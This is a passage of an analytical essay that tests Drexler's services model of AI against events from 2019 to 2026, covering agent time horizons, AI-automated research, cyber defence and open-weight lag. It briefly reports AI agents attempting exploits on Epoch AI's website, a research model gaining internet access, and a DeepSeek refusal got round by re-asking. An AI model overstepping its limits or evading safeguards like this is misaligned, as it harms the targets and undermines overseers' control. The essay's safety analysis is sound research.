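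If Scientist AI works, it could supply much of what Drexler wants from services without agents emerging by accident. It wouldn't stop anyone from building an agent on purpose. Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor inside an agentic system, and they exclude deliberate misuse from their argument. An owner could run the Predictor in a loop that repeatedly takes whichever action it predicts would make the owner richest, and better forecasts would make this a better agent. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one of several safeguards, along with independent verification and operational controls.

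Gwern's argument about intelligence also applies to the Predictor, which learns from a fixed dataset and can't choose the most informative experiments for its own training. People, or software with explicit rules, could choose the experiments and add the results to the next dataset. That may be slower, and a competitor who doesn't share Bengio's worries has no reason to accept the delay.

LawZero is still some way from a product. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article, the organisation started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, and in September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. But the design paper of July 2026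 gives only requirements, not a finished method, for the first stage, which is to rewrite training text. Companies already sell agents because users want them and they make business sense, as If Anyone Builds It explains in *Aren't AIs just tools?*. In AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio also calls for treaties and for guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

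### Pauses and bans

A pause lengthens the gap only if it delays agents more than services. If every developer stopped work for six months before services became superintelligent, both would arrive six months later and the gap would stay the same. People could use the time to negotiate and plan, but they wouldn't yet have the services Drexler's defences depend on. If developers stopped after superintelligent services had arrived, and people kept using those services to build defences, the gap would grow by six months.

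Voluntary pauses have so far lasted days or weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Eleven days may be enough to repair a containment system, but that is only about 1% of the 30 months in the invented example.

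A single company also has limited power to delay the world's first AGI agent. If it is two weeks ahead of its nearest rival, pausing can delay that agent by two weeks at most.

A law could bind every developer in a country. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. That month, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

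Neither ban is well suited to lengthening the gap. A ban on superintelligent ability would stop SI-level services along with agents. The effect of the narrower ban depends on how it defines "recursive self-improvement". If the term covers any AI that builds better AI, the ban would also stop the automated research that Drexler expects to produce the services. These could still be good laws for someone who thinks the world isn't ready for either services or agents, but they would postpone the gap more than extend it.

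A law that delayed only agents would have to define them by traits such as open-ended goals and self-modification. Drexler warns that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, which would make such a law hard to write, and an inspector could easily miss the few lines of code that remove an agent's budget limit. Ngo doubts that people can rely on global coordination to prevent unbounded agents, because it is hard and "humans are generally bad at it". A government might do better to regulate the companies that run the largest models. These companies process every request an agent makes to their models, so they could limit its budget and running time, but they couldn't enforce those limits on anyone who has a copy of the model.

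## The order in which AI abilities have arrived since 2019

Nearly eight years have passed since Drexler published his report, long enough to compare his forecast with what people have built.

### What people thought the model predicted

Soon after Drexler's report was published, participants on LessWrong struggled to list the boldest predictions that the services model made for the next ten years. Rohin Shah suggested that data would stay important, because in Bostrom's picture a superintelligent system can learn a great deal from very little data. He conceded that this prediction was not bold and that Bostrom would probably agree with it. Another participant guessed that Drexler would give a 15% chance that research would turn away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade, and that MIRI would give 25%. Researchers have kept to both methods so far. By those guesses,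 Drexler would have given this outcome an 85% chance and MIRI 75%, so it shifts the odds towards Drexler by a factor of only 1.13.

Shah also expected that when a breakthrough relied on tricks specific to one field, a more general design would soon replace it. This puzzled a participant who had thought the model implied poor returns to building general services. Shah replied that developers would build specialised services from very general components, and that a system specialised for surgery would still outperform an AGI used only for surgery.

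Richard Ngo proposed a test based on a list of cognitively difficult jobs, such as lawyer, doctor, engineer and chief executive. A job would count as automatable once a publicly available AI service let a skilled person do it equally well in under a quarter of the usual time, or let an unskilled person do it about as fast as a specialist used to. He expected most of the jobs to meet this standard within three quarters of the time between 2019 and the first single superhuman AGI.

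On that forecast, the gap between services and AGI is a quarter of the whole wait from 2019. It would be ten years if AGI arrived in 2059, but only two and a half if it arrived in 2029. Another participant objected that a short gap would be much less striking. Ngo answered that a figure in years would reflect guesses about when AGI will arrive more than the services model. That is a good reason to test the model using proportions, but Drexler's defences take the same number of months to build however long the wait has been.

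### From Go to the first agents

Narrow systems passed the best humans first. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero learned the game without studying any human play. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. All three do a bounded job far better than any person, so they are SI-level services. But the two Go systems were already famous when Drexler published, so they don't count as successful predictions of his.

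Eliezer Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero pointed towards general AI, because it became expert at Go using components that looked general and might produce many other kinds of expertise. Robin Hanson replied that only a broad set of skills would suggest this. Language models soon acquired a broad set of skills. In 2019, GPT-2 could continue a piece of text. A year later, GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, and by the end of 2022 people were using ChatGPT to write, translate and program.

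Hanson had also agreed that long-run data showing AI systems gaining ability without gaining complexity would favour Yudkowsky's side. Language models come fairly close to this pattern, since their basic design has changed much less than their size and training.

Agents followed quickly. In March 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop with tools and a goal. Within about a week, someone gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted some messages on Twitter, but it achieved nothing because the model was so bad at long tasks.

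### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has measured how quickly this weakness is disappearing. In Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers introduced the *time horizon*. They time skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then let an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its results. The curve has roughly this form:

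P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. The human times METR uses come from people who know little about the project beforehand, like new employees in their first week.

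The table below gives METR's figure for GPT-5 and METR measurements reported in the newsletter Understanding AI, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude is a family of AI models made by Anthropic.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Understanding AI |
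| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | The Next Web |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |

From GPT-2 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled twelve times in six and a half years. In the next six months it grew about fivefold, though that estimate is very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That means the horizon could have been doubling anywhere from every five months to about every five weeks since GPT-5. METR had too few long tasks to narrow this range, and by May 2026 it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

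*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

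This resembles the order Ngo expected. He thought AI would first take over jobs with plenty of training data, but the ease of checking an answer now seems to matter at least as much, because developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a computer can check the result. Training AI to choose a research direction is much harder, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

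Every task in METR's original suite has a defined end, so an agent that finishes a 12-hour task has delivered a bigger service, though an open-ended agent would need the same competence. ChatGPT was answering the public's questions almost three years before GPT-5 could finish a two-hour software task half the time. That delay is evidence for services arriving first, although neither model was superintelligent.

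### How much AI research AI does

AI research matters most to Drexler's argument, because a service that automates it can build the other services. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. A Ukrainian report on the same figures, *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Claude worked with employees on about 90% of their work. More than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the same time.

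Anthropic based the 26% on ratings from its own models, which may overrate work by similar models and miss ideas that researchers never wrote down. The comparison with February is also valid only if the raters applied the same standard in both months.

Even accurate ratings could make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater scores Claude's role in each of 100 projects from 0 to 10, and that a project counts as led by Claude if it scores at least 7. If one project already meets that threshold and 25 others move from 6 to 7, the share led by Claude rises from 1% to 26%, while the average score rises by only 0.25 points.

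The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would require Claude to help people with the work they still lead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a larger effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

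The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

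Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". But METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

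People also disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), the author doubts both the productivity claim in the title and Anthropic's view of what would follow from it. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold, about ten times what it had observed. The Redwood author guesses that making researchers' work five times faster would be enough. If so, the doubling that METR found requires much less automation than Anthropic's estimate suggests.

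The fourfold claim also helps check Ngo's prediction, because a person who is four times as productive needs a quarter of the time, which is his threshold. If a superhuman AGI arrived in 2027, most of the jobs on his list should have reached that threshold by 2025. In April 2026, even at a company that builds the best models, people were still disputing whether one group of workers had reached it.

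It is less clear how much of the thinking AI has taken over. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a fast improvement in a skill that researchers use every day, but choosing a next step is a smaller decision than choosing a project. METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that models were still poor at choosing projects in November.

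So far this fits Drexler's account of R&D automation well, since progress has sped up without a system that rewrites itself. One participant in the 2019 discussion said that in an intelligence explosion under the services model, a "soup of services" would improve quickly as a whole while people monitored what passed between its parts. Anthropic's 30,000 agents somewhat resemble that description.

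Drexler pictured a separate service for each step of the research, whereas Anthropic runs many copies of a few general models, and each copy can do any of the steps.

Most of this evidence comes from a single company. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that knowledge of R&D automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much AI companies actually automate their R&D, and proposes better measures.

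### Dozens of agents and one theorem

Mathematics shows much more clearly how general agents divide a large job. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and the agents rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People had expected this to take years, but Anthropic reports that the agents did it in 11 days.

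Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. The work went roughly as follows:

1. An agent posts a statement that the proof needs as a "card" in a shared graph, which shows which theorems depend on which others.
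2. Other agents usually check whether the statement is true before anyone tries to prove it.
3. An agent uses the graph to choose a card and writes a proof.
4. Lean accepts or rejects the proof.
5. Agents working on other cards search plain-language descriptions of the theorems and reuse what they need.

The checks in step 2 caught several false statements early. Agents also corrected one another's plans. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how one agent estimated that a lemma, or intermediate theorem, would take a few days. Another agent noticed that the lemma depended on a result already estimated to take months, and then found a shortcut for the curve that the proof of Fermat's theorem uses.

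The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words and word fragments), or about 200,000 per theorem. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

In some ways this project matches what Drexler described. It had a client and a clear end, its plan was in a graph that people could read, and each card was a bounded job. No single overseer kept the whole project in its memory, which helps answer Ngo's doubt about dividing that role. But agents running on a general-purpose research model wrote the statements, criticised them, planned the route and proved the results, so the division of labour didn't require the specialists that Drexler expected.

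Anthropic credits the change of platform for the success, which suggests that the failed attempts lacked good organisation. Turning capable models into a capable team therefore takes some work, but others can reuse the result. Researchers at Anthropic later connected three ordinary consumer subscriptions through Prove2Me, and the agents formalised another well-known theorem in three days.

Mathematics also makes teamwork unusually easy, because Lean checks every proof, so agents don't have to trust each other's work. No comparable program can accept or reject a proposed research direction. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalisation can now do. Anthropic itself contrasts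 the result with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

### Today's systems and the four traits

Drexler's AGI agent is general, autonomous and self-modifying, and has open-ended goals. Current systems have much more generality and autonomy than they have self-modification or open-ended goals.

A single AI model can prove theorems, write software and advise a patient, but its level varies a lot between tasks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models the research organisation tried on its own staff's tasks in November 2026 met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its capabilities index.

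Autonomy has advanced furthest. The Fermat agents chose nearly all of their own steps for 11 days, far beyond what the loops of 2023 did. Clients still choose the jobs, but agents don't always stay within them. In October 2026, agents in another company's evaluation attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website. An agent that breaks into computers to finish a bounded job has exceeded the limit on its resources, even if it would stop once the job was done.

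Self-modification is harder to score. A released model stays the same until its developers replace it, as Drexler said, but Claude now leads part of the research that produces the next Claude. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about a system that could develop its own successor without human help. Whether the current process counts as self-modification depends on how much people still decide, and at 26% they decide a great deal.

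The fourth trait, an open-ended goal, is the one current systems have least. The Fermat run and METR's tasks had defined endpoints, a theorem and a score respectively. The company that owns the agents has an open-ended goal, to keep building better models, but it gives the agents one bounded piece at a time. A user can run a system in a loop with an unlimited goal, as somebody did in 2023, but no system has yet been reliable enough to pursue one dangerously for long.

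### Two readings of the record

A defender of the services model can argue that it has held up. Today's agents do bounded tasks for clients, and Drexler always counted such agents as services. SI-level services exist in several fields but no system has all four traits, so services came first and the timing gap has already opened.

The length of the gap so far then depends on which service starts it:

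| SI-level service | First example | Gap by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | March 2016 | almost 11 years |
| Predicting protein structures | November 2020 | 6 years |
| Formalising a large existing proof | August 2026 | under 4 months |
| AI research as a whole | not yet | not yet open |

These gaps are minimum lengths, since no AGI agent has arrived to end them. But the longest ones start with services that do little for Drexler's strategy. Nobody could use a Go program to design defences, and protein prediction helps with only a few of them. The services with the broadest uses are the newest, so a defender of the model can't yet point to a gap of many years that starts with them.

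A critic can accept all these dates and still say that Drexler was wrong about what matters. Narrow systems were superhuman at Go before he wrote, and nobody disputed that more would follow. His distinctive claim was about comprehensive services, including the service of developing new services. The critic would say that general agents are now automating that development, so comprehensive services and agents are arriving together, as one product.

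On this reading, the gap that Drexler's strategy depends on hasn't started, and it may be very short when it does. By the time AI can do all AI research, the systems doing it will already be general and able to work for long periods without supervision. Converting them into agents would then take almost no time, and the gap would last about as long as everyone with access refrained from doing so.

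The critic's reading describes the systems better, but it has limits. A team of agents that stops when a proof is complete is much safer than one with no stopping point, even if the same model runs both, and a company can choose to maintain that difference for years. The defender is therefore right that agents in the industry's sense needn't end the gap. However, the record undermines Drexler's reason for expecting a delay, which is that an agent would need breakthroughs or complex integration that services could do without.

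In November 2026, METR found that AI lacked good judgement where nobody can quickly check the answer. An agent would seem to need this ability to outmanoeuvre governments over several years, and a service would seem to need it to plan a defence against such an agent. If one advance in training produces it, both the agent and the service could become possible within the same few months. Defenders can gain a head start mainly in work that a computer can check, such as proving that software is secure.

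## How quickly a lead in AI can be turned into protection

Some defenders got a head start of this kind in April 2026. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld the model from general release and let selected organisations use it first, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. The next seven months provide the best evidence so far about preparation time (P), which the gap must equal or exceed.

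The job was much easier than the one Drexler has in mind, because the defenders were preparing for human criminals and spies using similar models and did not have to invent a new kind of defence. They also worked entirely on software, which Drexler expects to be the quickest part of the preparation, so any delay they met would probably be worse in a programme that includes sensors and factories.

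### What the defenders received

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. By then the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

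The defenders' advantage over everyone else soon shrank. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that, in outside tests, a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

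The size of the lead depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

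The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April, and 262% more in May, than in the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too. Mythos Preview found just one more flaw, a minor one, in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, after its maintainers had already run several AI tools on it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

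A sudden advance in exploitation helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers need to find and exploit a flaw, while defenders need to find and fix it. Defenders still gain something, because they can confirm that a suspected flaw is real by having a model exploit it.

### From a found flaw to a repaired computer

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. After Claude flags a possible flaw, the work goes roughly as follows:

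1. An outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic skips this step for some flaws, for example when maintainers ask for the raw findings.
2. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, receive the report.
3. They write, test and release a patch.
4. People who use the software install the patch.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave the number of possible flaws, and Coopersmith (2026) shared the counts of reports and patches with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates from time to time.

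| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

After seven months, maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of everything Claude had flagged. The backlog had tripled. Maintainers released 532 patches in the 164 days between the two dates, a little over three a day. At that pace, they would need 3.8 years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports.

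That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and others will describe flaws too minor to fix. Even if half of the backlog needed no patch, the rest would still take almost two years to patch.

Anthropic writes in its May update that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws in their queue. The average presumably covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the flaws that were still unpatched, which are likely to take longer.

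The bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to dealing with them. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. A model that found flaws ten times faster would have lengthened their queue without getting anything repaired sooner.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) checked the published records after almost five months and found several discrepancies. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its more detailed ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Overrating wastes the maintainers' time because they can't tell which reports to read first. The number of reported flaws also fell between October and November because many had turned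 out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

Organisations that own their code were much faster, because their own engineers could make the repairs without waiting for a volunteer to answer a report. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic released that spring, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

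None of these counts includes the final step, in which users install the patch. Software developers usually wait about 45 days after releasing a patch before they publish the details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. But an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and a model that is good at exploitation helps turn that hint into an attack more quickly. The models that help defenders find flaws therefore also leave users less time to install the patches.

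Patches protect only against flaws that somebody has found, so defenders have to start again if next year's model can find subtler ones. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, however clever the attacker is.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Drexler's example of unhackable software was seL4, the small central part, or kernel, of an operating system. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a similar proof for the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years.

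AI has made this kind of work much cheaper. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes, software converted existing tests into formal statements of roughly this form:

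for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally on *x*.

Claude then had to prove the statement about the compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. The finished proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. Nobody needs to read them, because the checker rejects any mistakes, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*.

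A proof of this kind covers far more inputs than testing can. There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs smaller than 64 MB, and a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope. The proofs cover 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Within that model, and for inputs under 64 MB, each program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Several things fall outside this:

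- **Other uses of the library.** An application may call functions that no test calls. It may also run several threads at once, while the test programs have only one.
- **Other processors.** Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V chips, and the same source code compiles to different instructions on each kind of chip.
- **Wrong behaviour without a crash.** Mythos Preview found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. A library can accept a forged certificate and then exit normally, so a no-crash proof wouldn't have ruled this flaw out.

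The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the kind of processor in most PCs and servers. The companies produced the proof using frontier AI models with guidance from human experts.

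Proving more than the absence of crashes will be harder. Almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, so software could derive the statements to be proved from existing tests. To prove that a hospital's login system admits only the right people, somebody first has to define exactly who those people are, including the locum doctor who starts at midnight. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing such specifications and choosing what to model. They describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but finding them didn't establish that the remaining code was correct.

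In one Anthropic result that is closer to seL4, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, though most software has no such standard to follow.

The seL4 team proved that a kernel behaves correctly, while most of the new proofs show only that certain programs don't crash. Dividing 20 person-years by 123 libraries therefore wouldn't give a valid measure of the speedup. The new proofs are still valuable because, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, most security flaws come from memory errors. The same article recommends that defenders also look for measures that work on larger codebases and help sooner.

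The history of seL4 also suggests that deployment can be slow. Its developers finished the first proof in 2009. Seventeen years later, most computers still run operating systems that nobody has proved secure, and Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major one. An organisation that switches operating systems has to adapt or replace its programs and retrain its staff. AI can do much of the programming, but the organisation still has to decide that the change is worth the trouble.

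### How long the best models stay ahead

Toner's adaptation buffer gives a way to judge whether defenders are fast enough. If it starts on date F and ends on date W, when anyone can run a model with the dangerous ability, defences against misuse will be ready in time if

W − F ≥ P,

where P is now the time it takes to prepare for that one ability.

The spread happens mainly through open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. The developer can't monitor how people use these models or withdraw them, and users can often remove their safeguards. One such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it, but the testers got round this by asking again. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, had similar skills but cost $12.50 per task on tasks that both models always solved, compared with $0.28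 for V4-Pro.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a "preparation time" for defenders. It compares GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, with earlier closed models, which people can use only through the developer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2's successor, using Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, have measured the lag in general ability.

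| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | best available | 4 months on average |
| General ability on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

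General ability seems to spread faster than hacking ability. Among hacking tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, though well below the strongest closed American models.

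AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, which may mean the buffer is shrinking. But Barry's later figure is no shorter, and the two figures come from different tests.

It is uncertain whether any open-weight model can yet hack as well as Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported Barry's result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, between six and seven months earlier, so the buffer for its hacking ability was probably at least six months. That was long enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws in its browser, but far too short for the volunteers to clear their queue, which still held 4,458 reports.

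Anthropic's restricted release let defenders use more of the buffer. If the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have used the same model from the first day. The restriction didn't necessarily make the buffer longer, since other companies could still develop and publish similar models.

The buffer is much less useful against an AGI agent. It is the delay between the best models gaining an ability and people being able to run that ability freely. The first dangerous agent will more likely run on the newest model, perhaps inside the company that trained it, in which case defenders will have no lead over it.

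### Defences that people have to manufacture

People can't copy protection against an engineered pathogen as they copy a software patch. They have to make it in factories and deliver it. Moderna's vaccine against COVID-19 shows how the time divides up:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Testing and authorisation | 13 January to 18 December 2020 | 340 |
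| Deployment until the end of 2021 | 18 December 2020 to 31 December 2021 | 378 |

The design stage began when scientists in China published the genome of the virus, and the testing stage ended when American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use. Several companies made vaccines with enormous public support, and by the end of 2021 about half the world's people had completed a first course.

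Design took two of the 720 days. If a superintelligent service had done it instantly, the world would have reached the same point on 29 December 2021 instead of 31 December.

This understates what AI could contribute, because the two-day design drew on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA. AI might do comparable research on an unfamiliar pathogen in weeks. It might also help plan trials and build factories. But Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, and a trial that measures protection has to wait until enough volunteers have been exposed to the virus. If AI had made design and testing ten times faster while deployment took as long as before, the total would have fallen from 720 days to 412.

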